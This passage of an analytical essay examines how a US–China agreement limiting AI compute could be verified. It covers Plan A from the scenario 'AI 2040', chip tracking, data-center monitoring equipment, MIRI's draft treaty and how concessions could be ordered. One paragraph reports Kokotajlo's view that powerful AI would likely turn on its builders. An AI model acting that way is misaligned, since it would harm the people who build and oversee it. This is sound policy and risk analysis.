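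Mutual inspection is a good trade only if China cannot learn much about American cheating from outside, as the invented case from earlier illustrates. At medium inspection, with each country inspecting the other, China was 1.2 short of accepting. If only China admitted inspectors, and it had no other way to detect American cheating, its expected loss from missed cheating would rise from 1.2 to 6, and its shortfall would also rise from 1.2 to 6. Access to American sites is therefore worth 4.8 to China, while the United States loses only 2 by being inspected. But if spies and the American press would catch half of any American cheating anyway, access is worth only 1.8 to China, which is less than the United States loses.

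The most detailed plan for such a trade, including the practical steps of mutual inspection, is Plan A, the course recommended in *AI 2040*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published this scenario in July 2026. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) called Plan A a recommendation, "*not* a prediction", when they announced it, and neither government has offered anything like it. *AI 2040* assumes that the United States makes wise decisions, then tries to work out how China and others would realistically respond. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set politics and greed aside. The group gives Plan A or something similar a 5–20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published a long interview with Kokotajlo.

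### From the chip factory to the declared site

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains the procedure in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In the scenario, a series of alarming AI models in the late 2020s convinces an American president that the race is out of control, and the president proposes joint regulation to China.

The two governments start with the supply of new chips. Few companies can design advanced AI chips (Nvidia and Huawei are the main examples), and few factories can make them. Washington and Beijing tell these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and both send auditors to the factories. Alexander calls this step easy because the companies are all in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". Taiwan, which has the most important factories, might dispute this. The critic Dave Friedman, in *AI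 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to bargain for technology, exemptions and security guarantees.

The governments then trace the chips that already exist. Most are in data centers that are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city. Investigators trace the rest through the sales records of Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and others. Ordinary phones and laptops are exempt. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander puts the price of one H100 at $40,000 and argues that hundreds of small chips would be a poor substitute because they exchange data too slowly.

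Once the two countries know where nearly all the chips are, they move them to declared data centers, the plan's "whitesites". Technicians install monitoring equipment, and the rival's auditors confirm that it works and that nobody has tampered with it. Auditors at the factories make sure new chips go to declared sites too. Kokotajlo expects the first round of equipment to cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment to add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion site.

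Finally, the two countries agree on a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek continue to train and sell models below it. Each government regulates its own companies, and the other checks that they comply. In the mid-2030s, the two countries hold the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts and spend roughly ten years using models at that level to learn how to make more powerful ones safe.

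A ceiling on capability addresses the danger more directly than a cap on calculations, but it is harder to check. Inspectors can estimate a training run's size from its chips, whereas measuring what a model can do would require joint tests that give developers a reason to hide their models' abilities. The two governments would also have to agree on when to raise the ceiling, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for lacking procedures for such decisions.

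### Why China might agree, and why Washington might not

The paper gives two reasons to think China would accept. China's leaders would share some American fears, including that AI could disrupt society or kill everyone. They would also be losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve their position.

There is some evidence that Chinese leaders worry about uncontrolled competition. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a call for more work on verification, quotes Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning at Davos in January 2025 that disorderly competition over AI could become a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. But this warning doesn't show whether China would accept inspectors. A tie also offers Chinese leaders little if they think they can close an eight-month gap on their own.

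Friedman objects that Plan A wins China's consent with the concessions Washington would find hardest to accept: American algorithms, time for Chinese companies to catch up, and a place near the frontier. If the deal instead preserved the American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. He also thinks Chinese leaders could fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI they control to stronger AI that foreigners inspect.

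His objection fits the earlier calculation, in which the United States came out 2 ahead at medium inspection, before giving anything up. If it values its lead at more than 2, a deal that leaves the two countries tied is worse for it than no deal, however good the monitors are. Kokotajlo answers that the lead is worth much less than officials think. He believes that very powerful AI systems built under current conditions would more likely than not turn on the people who built them, and that a president might use such systems to end American democracy. Someone who agrees would put the benefit of a limit far above 10. American officials would therefore have to change their minds about the danger before Plan A required anything from China.

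### What the figures assume

Alexander reports the paper's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. He concludes that Washington could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in declared data centers, leaving at most 1.5% hidden.

The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could secretly acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing. The earlier figure of 1.5% was a share of China's own chips. If China has a tenth of the world's AI computing, that 1.5% is 0.15% of the world total, or about 0.2% of American computing. The top of the supplement's range would be 14% of China's chips, or 2% of American computing.

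The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently, that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that Washington gets no unambiguous evidence of the diversion. It also depends on good sales records. Epoch AI's low estimate of the chips smuggled into China, cited earlier, is already about 1.4% of the world total at the end of 2025, and its high estimate is about 8%. Many of those chips probably sit in large data centers that inspectors would find, but not through sales records.

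The smuggled share of chips should shrink if production keeps growing and governments track the new chips. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, and even the high estimate of 1.6 million smuggled ones would be only 0.8% of that. Years of careful tracking before a deal would therefore help inspectors more than an equally careful search afterward. Thomas Larsen (2026) says in *Plan A*, a post on further research, that the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains quite uncertain.

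The other important figure is the time China would need to build something decisive with its hidden chips, which Alexander reports as "somewhere north of a decade". In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while open projects use about half of the world's 200 million for research, or 200 times as many.

How long that advantage lasts depends on how fast the hidden project's methods improve. Suppose the open projects would need one year and 100 million chips to build a decisive system, and the hidden project must do the same amount of work with chips that never wear out. The table shows how long it would take with the scenario's 500,000 chips, and with 2.8 million, which would be 1.4% of the world total. These are rough sums, much simpler than the paper's model.

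| What each hidden chip achieves | Time with 500,000 chips | Time with 2.8 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| The same every year | 200 years | 36 years |
| 50% more every year | 11 years | 7 years |
| Twice as much every year | 7 years | 5 years |
| Three times as much every year | 5 years | 3 years |

On these assumptions, the hidden project needs more than a decade only if its methods improve by less than about 57% a year with the smaller stock, or about 24% with the larger one. The pace of improvement therefore matters more to judging Plan A than whether inspectors find 98% or 99% of the chips.

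Under the plan, the open projects improve their models mostly by adding chips, and both governments deliberately hold back better algorithms, because a covert project can copy an algorithm but not a data center. In a discussion of the announcement by the AI Futures Project, one commenter predicted that researchers would still find a method efficient enough to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, and proposed restricting what they may publish. One of the plan's authors replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to stricter rules if the political will appeared. Another participant pointed out that secrecy might not save the deal either, because if American and Chinese researchers worked in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the discovery and could use it in secret.

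Inspecting data centers can't solve that problem. Alexander accepts that once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, the two countries can no longer make a deal without trusting each other. Another version of the plan would let algorithms improve and restrict the supply of chips instead. One Plan A author considers this version competitive with Plan A. It would be easier to enforce because inspectors can count chips but have no similar way to track ideas. However, the better algorithms would make each hidden chip more useful.

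One estimate puts the chance that a covert project both stays hidden and advances fast enough to win at less than 10%. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China would gain from signing and cheating even if the covert project failed, because the agreement would slow America down. But China would get that benefit by complying, so it better explains why China might sign than why it would cheat. A covert project would put the benefit at risk, since discovery could end the agreement and restart a race that China was losing.

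### Six ways to check

Plan A depends on monitoring equipment that can show whether a declared data center is doing what its owner claims. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a RAND working paper based on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, divides the inspectors' work into four jobs. First, they check that declared models and their outputs came from the declared work. Second, they check that the models have the required properties, such as passing a safety test. Third, they account for all the computing at known sites. Fourth, they look for undeclared data centers or large, scattered collections of undeclared chips.

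The paper identifies six largely independent ways to do these jobs. It covers the use of thousands of AI chips for months at a time.

| Approach | How it works | What the inspector could learn | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip records traces of its own activity | Potentially everything the chip did, unless a sealed system analyzes the records | Some features are common, but serious technical and security problems remain and some chips may need replacing |
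| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined copy the data passing between chips | Models, code and customer data, unless the analysis is sealed | Technicians could add them to existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Readings show how much computing took place, and trusted machines repeat samples of the declared work | How busy the site is, plus the code and data in the repeated samples | Engineers still have to solve technical problems, make the sensors and build the trusted machines |
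| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations through a protected channel | Whatever the employee knows and chooses to report | Nearly ready, but the results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors question employees and compare their answers | Work practices, and secrets that someone lets slip | Inspectors already know how to do this, but some people lie well |
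| National intelligence | Each country spies on the other | Anything its agencies can collect, with no limits set by the host | In use already, but its success is hard to judge and its evidence is hard to show to others |

The approaches that could verify compliance most conclusively are the least ready. Whistleblower programs and interviews need no new technology, so the two governments could start them soon after signing an agreement. Baker and colleagues think it will probably remain possible to evade the technical approaches until researchers make substantial progress.

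Using several approaches at once makes up for weaknesses in each. Suppose each had a 40% chance of exposing a violation. Three independent approaches would catch it about 78% of the time and all six about 95%, close to the detection rates for medium and high levels of inspection in the invented case. But the three approaches that rely on people may not be independent. If a violation involves only a few loyal engineers under close watch, whistleblowing, interviews and spying could all fail for the same reason, and their combined chance of detecting it would be nearer 40% than 78%.

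The technical approaches also share a weakness, which is that a monitor can record only what happens where it is installed. Baker and colleagues would supplement the search for undeclared sites with satellite images and public information. They also warn that a verification system could expose secrets or concentrate power, and suggest limiting it to large-scale computing.

### The equipment in 2026

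The most useful technical work of 2026 tries to avoid needing a chip that both countries trust. Neither country could easily confirm that the other had not hidden something in a complicated processor, so a plan that depends on such a chip could stall for years.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable that carries information between a group of AI chips and the outside world. The taps calculate a fingerprint of everything that passes through. The host keeps the data. The inspector gets only the fingerprints, but can later pick any of them and demand the matching data.

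The data an inspector demands would still contain business secrets and customers' conversations. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that the host would place a random sample of it in a sealed computing environment, which would release only an answer in a format agreed beforehand. The inspector needs that answer to be accurate, while the host needs the environment to reveal nothing else. Both can check its work by repeating the calculations on separate machines, so the only parts both must trust are simple analog ones that they can examine. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how the two sides could use the same data to distinguish training from answering customers, or to check that a site runs only approved models.

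Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If 1% of the records came from forbidden training, a sample of 300 would include at least one about 95% of the time. If only one record in 10,000 did, the same sample would include one about 3% of the time, and inspectors would need about 30,000 records for a 95% chance of finding one. The method should be much better at catching a large training run than a small one.

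Engineers have begun to build some of this. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes a pilot that combines network taps with repeated calculations on one rack of H200 chips. Amodo is also working on power analysis and on ways to wipe a rack's memory, so that the owner cannot build up a forbidden model there over time. An early wiping test took about 24 hours for one rack, which could not serve customers during that time.

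One rack is much smaller than a data center with 100,000 chips. Cankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* leaves open whether engineers can split the optical signals inside a data center without weakening them too much, and whether factories can make enough taps that handle the traffic. He recommends starting with a demonstration at a site that only runs finished models, which would be easier to check because answering a customer requires much less communication between racks than training does. Kokotajlo also wants companies to develop kits that would convert existing sites to run only finished models.

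Estimates of when the whole system could be ready vary widely. Alexander says one to two years, though he has recommended grants to some of the organizations building it. Harack and colleagues thought five years of serious effort would probably be enough. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more optimistic, and lists the amount of computing, its location and its division between training and use among the things inspectors could verify already or soon. Part of the disagreement is about what has to be verified, since inspectors can count the chips in a rival's building long before they can prove what those chips calculated without seeing the rival's secrets.

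Some people who do not advocate slowing AI down also support the research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing development would do more good than harm, and they want to extend the American lead over China. They still urge Washington to speed up work on verification so that it has the option of an agreement between governments that distrust each other.

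### Trust and spying

Plan A's supporters call it "trustless", meaning that each country could join even if it expected the other to cheat as much as possible. Friedman rejects the word because the parties would still have to trust each other's initial declarations of computing power, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors. They would also have to accept rules about which sites are secret and which evidence counts, and believe that the other side wouldn't use inspections to spy.

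The fingerprinting designs address the hardware problem fairly well, at least on paper, but not the problem of incomplete declarations. If China declares 95% of its chips and hides the rest, even perfect equipment at the declared sites will monitor only that 95%. Plan A tries to address this with factory audits and sales records, which is why its chip tracking matters more than its monitors. But Washington would have to trust the records of Chinese manufacturers for years in which it had no auditors in their factories.

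Friedman also argues that much of the equipment does not exist. He notes that the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection, reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Yet the scenario goes from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. The best reply is that a first deal could rely on people counting chips, reading power meters and interviewing staff while engineers finish the equipment. Inspectors could then tell whether a site was busy, but not what it was doing. That could be enough to support a rule that a data center stay switched off, but not yet a limit on what models can do.

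His doubts about the governments are harder to answer. He thinks the plan requires each country to have the other's strengths. The United States would need to direct private companies as firmly as China does, despite opposition in Congress and the courts. China would need to accept independent audits and disclose work connected to its military. He also cites the plan's estimate that the deal has about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, roughly the time the plan sets aside for making AI safe. He would start with managed access to declared civilian sites and concessions that either side could reverse.

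Fear of espionage has grown with the value of what inspectors might see. Andrew Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that China used to have limited motives for stealing American AI. Leading models now give an advantage in cyber operations, and the companies that run them hold lists of thousands of newly found software vulnerabilities. He said China would have to steal Anthropic's Mythos model to find out what it could do, because Anthropic did not let outsiders try it freely.

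Monitoring equipment can protect some secrets much better than others. Suppose someone could send 1,000 bits a second out of a sealed environment. Leaking a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 250 years, but leaking a page of text describing a new training method would take about 24 seconds. An inspector with a good memory could memorize that page and would not need a device. Washington could therefore admit inspectors with little fear of losing a whole model, but it would have more trouble protecting the ideas behind one.

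### Publishing the research

Plan A proposes to deal with leaking ideas by making most of them public. Under this policy, which it calls total research transparency, anyone could see the training code, designs and experimental results that an AI company's researchers see, and could run the same experiments. The models' weights and customers' data would stay protected.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, defends this idea in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Her main argument is that researchers do not yet know which details of training will turn out to be dangerous, so a regulator that has to request specific facts will miss things it did not think to ask about. Complete access would let outside scientists find problems nobody had predicted. She also argues that enforcement would be easier, because researchers at rival companies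 could see violations and publicly object to them, even if the rule was vague.

She draws on her experience with a METR report on the risk that developers could lose control of their AI systems. METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance and could not just ask them to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and publicists reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove information. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss everything it had received. When the group could talk to others, those people raised considerations it had missed.

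This is good evidence that outsiders learn too little when companies control the questions. It is less clear whether complete openness would help a bargain. Openness would let American researchers look for forbidden work at Chinese companies, and it would make a stolen training method nearly worthless. But it would also give American know-how to China, including any covert project China was running. The proposal to hold back better algorithms is partly an attempt to limit that damage, so the two policies depend on each other. If companies kept discovering more efficient methods and published them all, hidden chips would move quickly toward the last row of the earlier table.

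Cotra accepts that Washington would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. In practice, she expects a more limited system built on outside auditors, some of whom would work inside the companies. They could look around freely without publishing what they saw. That is probably the more realistic model for a deal between rivals, although it again raises the question of whose auditors they would be.

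### Is equal access an equal burden?

Equal access would burden the two countries differently, and the difference does not always favor the same side.

The ceiling on capability would restrict the United States more at first. If both countries froze it at the level of the best American model while China was eight months behind, American companies would have to stop advancing at once, while Chinese companies could continue for eight months. American companies also keep their best models closed, while most leading Chinese developers publish theirs, so an inspector intent on theft would find more worth stealing in American data centers than in Chinese ones.

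China would be giving up different secrets. Kyle Chan told the House select committee on China that export controls and a shortage of capital have forced Chinese developers to rely on engineering to get more out of fewer chips. If those methods are their main advantage, inspectors who learned them could help American companies apply them to seven times as much computing power. Monitoring equipment protects engineering methods less well than it protects any other kind of secret.

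Military secrets may be harder to separate from civilian work in China. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) found that at least 88 of the 856 organizations involved in building Chinese AI data centers, about one in ten, had documented ties to the armed forces, the defense industry or organizations under US sanctions. The count comes from a commercial intelligence firm and an American policy group, and a tie to the armed forces does not prove that a given site does military work. American AI companies also serve the Pentagon, so both governments would probably want to exclude some buildings from inspection, and each would suspect the other of hiding forbidden training there.

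Negotiators would also have to decide what to make equal, such as total visits or visits per chip. The United States has about 14 million H100-equivalents and China about 2 million, or 70% and 10% of a world total of 20 million. One visit for every 100,000 H100-equivalents would mean 140 visits to American sites and 20 to Chinese ones, and American companies would surely complain. If each country received 50 visits, China would get one for every 40,000 H100-equivalents and the United States one for every 280,000, a sevenfold difference. Even equally thorough checks would let the United States hide far more computing relative to its rival's total, as the earlier example of unequal assurance showed. If Beijing's main worry is a secret American program, it should ask for more than equal access.

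## Choosing the order of steps

Suppose China opens its data centers in January and the United States promises to license chips in June. By June, American inspectors have learned how the sites work, and the United States could break its promise and still have that knowledge. If the United States licenses the chips first, China could keep them and turn the inspectors away. The side that moves first always risks losing something, and how much it risks depends on the order of the steps.

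Inspection rights are also worth little until the equipment works. In the earlier invented example, the United States came out 6 behind under low inspection, before counting any concessions it made. If it made concessions for medium inspection while engineers were still testing network taps on a single rack, it would get only low inspection and end up more than 6 behind.

A verified limit needs an agreed order of steps, unlike Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel," in which neither country's steps depend on the other's. Plan A starts at the chip factories and ends with a shared ceiling on capability, but other analysts would start elsewhere.

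### MIRI's draft treaty

The most complete draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with a commentary on each.

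Under their draft, nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, a hundredth of the cap in the earlier examples. Developers had already passed that level by 2025, when DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much. Further training of models that existed before the treaty could use up to 10²³ calculations. For a new run between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to show its code and data to the treaty's technical staff, then get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The drafters would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

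Each country would have 120 days to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025, into declared sites. If inspectors could not tell what the chips at a site were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. This rule could work before the verification equipment is finished, because a person can confirm that a machine is off without new technology. It would burden the United States most, since it has about seven times as much computing power as China, but it would give American companies a strong reason to help finish the equipment.

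The United States and China would each run their own verification effort through their intelligence agencies, alongside an international technical body that would have to pass everything it learned to both governments unfiltered. Each government could therefore reach its own conclusions. This matters because, as the draft is written, either could block a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory. Such an inspection needs the consent of every member of the governing council, and the council's first members are the United States and China.

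Besides protection from superintelligence, the draft offers China freer access to chips. Chip sales between members would be approved by default, which would reverse current American policy. China would also get an equal say on the council, a veto over many American training runs and a halt to a race it is losing. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead.

The chips would be worth less to China because nobody could use them to train a large model, though Chinese companies could still run existing models on them. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the council's approval, and the draft restricts research into better chip manufacturing. If that restriction covered China's attempts to match what Taiwan's factories can already do, China would stay dependent on foreign chips, which Beijing has been trying hard to avoid.

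### Six stages to the full treaty

The paper acknowledges that neither government is ready to sign this, so an appendix describes how the two countries could work up to it, in what the paper calls "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". The appendix gives no dates and almost no tests for moving from one stage to the next, so most of the last column below is inferred from what the following stage would require.

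| Stage | What the two countries exchange | What they would need to show before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Declarations | Promises to avoid certain uses of AI and not to be first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, plus limited data on chips | Figures that the other side's intelligence agencies find believable |
| 2. Disclosure | Secure channels, yearly confidential reports on the most consequential AI systems, data center locations and capacities, and advance notice of large training runs | Reports that match satellite images and other intelligence |
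| 3. Trials | Proposed limits, safety commitments and tests of ways to verify how chips are used | Checks that work on real chips, and an agreed text |
| 4. The treaty | The training cap, monitored sites and freer chip sales | Limits that both sides believe are holding |
| 5. Safety work | Research on controlling superintelligence and preventing its misuse, and joint protection of critical infrastructure | Possibly a record of several years of solving such problems, and broad agreement that the methods work |
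| 6. Superintelligence | Development under continued joint safeguards | |

This order favors the United States. China would reveal the locations and capacities of its data centers in stage 2, but chip sales would become easier only in stage 4. The United States would make the same disclosures, but outsiders already know much more about American sites than about Chinese ones. To get Beijing's consent, a designer would have to make some chip sales easier before stage 4.

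By December 2026 the two governments had carried out small parts of the first two stages. The incident channel resembles a stage 2 measure, but neither country has declared its data centers to the other or promised to give notice of training runs.

Scher and colleagues also think a gradual roundup of chips is risky because it gives governments more chances to hide some. They propose starting with the largest clusters. They calculate that 100,000 H100s could reach the training cap in under three hours, so a cluster of that size would be registered on the first day. A cluster of 1,000 would need about 12 days to reach the cap and would be registered by day 10. A cluster of 100 would need 117 days and would be registered by day 100.

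According to the appendix, the smallest clusters the draft covers are expected to register only in the second year, long after the draft's 120-day deadline. The delay would do little harm, because these clusters would need about two years to break the limit. A more modest package could follow the same principle, with inspectors starting at the sites that could break the limit fastest, which are also the easiest to find.

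### Starting with allies or with preparation

An earlier plan, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), relies on institutions that governments had already begun to build. It proposes an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The paper describes the work in each of the agency's five phases of development but sets no formal test for finishing a phase, so the last column is again partly inferred.

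| Phase | What the members exchange | What they would need to show before the next phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Evaluations | Results of government tests on new frontier models | Tests that governments and companies find useful |
| 2. A network of institutes | Test data, staff and news of planned training runs | Common methods of testing |
| 3. Shared safeguards | Agreed risk thresholds and security standards | Rules that members apply at home |
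| 4. Monitoring | Checks of companies' conduct against their promises, and trials of remote monitoring | Monitoring that works without revealing what the chips calculate |
| 5. Trial inspections | Access to randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring | |

The inspections in phase 5 would depend on separate work on chips. Governments would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owner, then audit those records, and then require security features in the chips. Finally, they would sell large numbers of advanced chips only to countries that followed the agency's rules. A country that broke the rules could regain access by complying again.

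Belfield thought the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because of US–China rivalry, Chinese anger at the chip controls and fears of Chinese spying. Starting with allies would let Washington test inspections on friendly countries before it exposed any secrets to a rival, but China would then face rules it hadn't helped write. The governments that began joint testing without China in 2024 have completed much of phase 2 but still have no agency that inspects data centers.

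The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes that Washington prepare at home before it bargains, exchanging nothing with China at this stage. The government's AI testing office and American companies would develop verification technology together, run prize competitions and build a data center whose work outsiders could fully verify.

American and Chinese officials would also prepare through the official dialogue that began in September 2026. They would write joint guidelines on the risks of AI that does AI research, and discuss which verification technologies to use and whether the auditors should come from the two countries or a third party. Each side would give and receive the same thing, so neither would need compensation. The two countries would consider slowing automated AI research only if it crossed a danger threshold that experts had set beforehand. That threshold is the clearest condition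 in any of these plans for moving to a new step, though IFP does not specify its level.

American involvement might make other governments trust the technology less, so ideally they would take part in the research or at least be able to see it. IFP thinks speed matters more than their support. IFP is probably right about a first prototype, but Chinese fears of backdoors could delay acceptance of a finished American device by years.

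IFP would tighten chip controls during the same period. It puts America's advantage in computing power at about tenfold and thinks stricter controls could raise it above a hundredfold, which would give Washington more leverage. This makes the order harder to turn into a bargain, because Washington would be asking Beijing to help design inspections while further restricting its access to chips, with no promise to restore it.

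### Paying in parts

An invented example shows what phasing can and cannot do. Suppose the United States offers China a concession in exchange for access to four groups of data centers. China would gain 12 points from the concession, and the United States would lose 12. For each group opened, China would lose 2 points, mostly through exposed secrets, and the United States would gain 4. If both sides kept all their promises, each would end up 4 points ahead.

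If Washington pays all 12 at the start, China can keep the money and open nothing. If Washington pays 3 before each opening and stops after a refusal, the most it can lose at one step falls from 12 to 3. The table shows the outcome for each side if China takes a payment and then refuses to open the next group.

| When China refuses | China's total | US total |
|---|---|---|
| After the first payment | 3 | −3 |
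| After the second | 4 | −2 |
| After the third | 5 | −1 |
| After the fourth | 6 | 0 |
| Never | 4 | 4 |

Refusing at once would now give China 3 instead of 4. But China does best by cooperating three times and refusing the fourth, because by then it has the last payment. If it opened the last group, it would lose 2 and get nothing in return.

Washington can foresee this, so it has no reason to make the fourth payment. The third payment then becomes the last one, and the same problem arises. If both sides reason this way back to the first step, Washington never makes the first payment. Having China open each group before being paid doesn't help, because Washington would then have no reason to make the final payment, and China would hold back instead.

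Real governments are rarely this rigid. The United States and China also trade aircraft, farm goods and rare earths, and a government that cheats in one deal may suffer for it in another. A very small last step would also make refusal less tempting. Still, the example shows why dividing a fixed payment into more parts is not enough.

An exchange that both sides renew has no known last step. Suppose that each year the United States grants China licenses that benefit it by 3 units, and China admits inspectors, which harms it by 2. If China refused inspectors after receiving a year's licenses, it would avoid a harm of 2 but lose a net benefit of 1 in every later year. It should therefore cooperate if it expects the exchange to last at least two more years on average, which requires at least a two in three chance of renewal each year.

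Chip access may suit this arrangement, since Belfield argues that companies have to keep buying new generations of chips to compete at the frontier. But a company can still use old chips for a training run just above a fixed cap.

American politics can also create a last step. The president's term ends in January 2029. If both governments expected the next president to cancel the licenses, China would have little reason to admit inspectors after receiving the licenses for 2028. A law that let the program continue unless Congress voted to stop it would make the end less predictable, but Congress would have to pass the law first.

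MIRI's draft is meant to solve the problem by having no end date and setting strict conditions for leaving. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, give up or disable all its large clusters. A country that wanted to leave might not comply with these conditions.

### A sample schedule

The schedule below is an illustration, not a proposal from any government or analyst. It assumes talks succeed in time for the schedule to begin in January 2027. Both countries would take every verification step, and the American concessions would grow as access increased. The amounts of computing are invented.

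| Months | Verification step | American concession | Can either side take it back? | Needed before the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Each country lists its civilian data centers above 10,000 H100-equivalents | No new chip controls during this step | Neither can take back its list, but Washington could add controls later | Lists that match satellite images and power use |
| 4–9 | Inspectors count chips and read power meters at three sites in each country | Licenses for Chinese companies to rent 10,000 H200s abroad | China can send inspectors home, and the operator can cut off the chips the same day | Chip counts that match the lists |
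| 10–18 | A training cap takes effect at listed sites, and engineers from both countries test monitoring equipment | Licenses to rent 50,000 H200s, renewed every three months | Either side can stop | Equipment that catches at least 80% of forbidden runs staged as tests |
| 19 onward | Continuous monitoring at all listed sites, with short-notice visits | Yearly licenses for older American chips, as China destroys chips of equal computing power | Neither can undo a completed swap, but either can stop the next one | Renewal each year, with no final year |

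When China gives up something it cannot take back, such as a list of sites, it should get something equally permanent in return. In the first step, it gets the American list. When China admits inspectors, whom it could later send home, the United States can offer rented computing power, which it could also withdraw.

Chips that China would own come last because the United States could not recover them. If China destroyed chips with the same computing power as those it received, its total would not change, so the swap should not make a breakout faster. China would gain less from a swap than from an ordinary purchase, although newer chips usually cost less to run. If China refused, negotiators could let it destroy half as much computing power as it received and accept that its total would grow.

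The list is also limited to large sites so that Washington could check much of China's list before any inspector traveled. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably already find data centers with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Requiring smaller sites too would produce a longer list that nobody could confirm.

The 80% test comes from medium inspection in the earlier hypothetical case. Engineers would stage forbidden training runs without telling the monitors' operators. A government trying to cheat would probably work harder to hide its runs than engineers conducting a test, so passing would be encouraging but not conclusive.

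### The cost of slowness

On this schedule, the cap takes effect in October 2027 and full monitoring begins in July 2028. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher, which IFP cites as a reason to prepare, is March 2028. Even on this optimistic schedule, full monitoring would therefore begin four months after OpenAI hopes to have AI doing its research.

It could easily take longer. If the first step took 18 months instead of three, which would fit Asia Society's forecast for the dialogue, the cap would not take effect until January 2029, when a new American president takes office. The IAEA is an even less encouraging precedent. According to Belfield, it took 13 years after its founding to agree on its model for inspections.

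During the delay, training gets easier to hide, perhaps faster than in the earlier example of the hidden site with 5,000 chips. That example assumed that the calculations needed for a given ability halve each year, but Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that they fall to a third. After two years at that rate, the site's training run would take about 220 days instead of 2,000. IFP thinks the improvement may be at least tenfold a year, which after two years would leave inspectors 20 days or less to find the run.

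Waiting could also make the inspections more intrusive. If companies train models that can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors will have to check how people use finished models as well as whether anyone is training new ones. Scher and colleagues think governments probably had no large secret data centers in 2025 but may build them as they come to see what is at stake.

The two countries could save time by agreeing on all the steps at the start, so that a successful inspection led to the next concession without another round of talks. They could also test equipment while inspectors were still counting chips. Much of the work IFP recommends needs no agreement with China, so the United States could begin it immediately.

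A bolder choice would be to start with the limit and rely on intelligence, chip counts and power readings until better equipment was ready. In the invented case, at low inspection, the United States lost 16 from missed cheating and the inspections, and gained only 10 from the limit. If Washington valued the limit at more than 16, it would do better with these crude checks than with no limit while it waited. China already came out 2 ahead at that level of inspection, so it would need no payment. Scher and colleagues, who consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, would value the limit at far more than 16. IFP, which would slow automated research only if it proved dangerous, would probably value it at less than 16 for now.

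## Responding to suspected cheating

Inspectors who rely on crude checks will miss some violations and suspect some compliant sites. A month of heavy power use at a Chinese data center could come from a forbidden training run or from a busy month of permitted work. The US would have to respond before it knew which, and an overreaction could end an agreement that China was keeping.

### How often an alarm would be real

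Suppose inspectors check 1,000 data centers, of which 20 (2%) are cheating. The check catches 80% of the cheating sites and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. Inspectors would flag 16 cheating sites and 49 honest ones. Only about 25% of the alarms would be real, even though the check is fairly accurate, because there are so many more honest sites.

The table shows what happens if inspectors check every flagged site again before they call it a violation.

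| Rule for confirming a violation | Confirmed alarms | Share that are real | Share of cheaters caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 65 | 25% | 80% |
| Two independent checks with the same error rates | 15 | 84% | 64% |
| The same two checks, but half of the wrongly flagged sites also fail the second | 37 | 34% | 64% |
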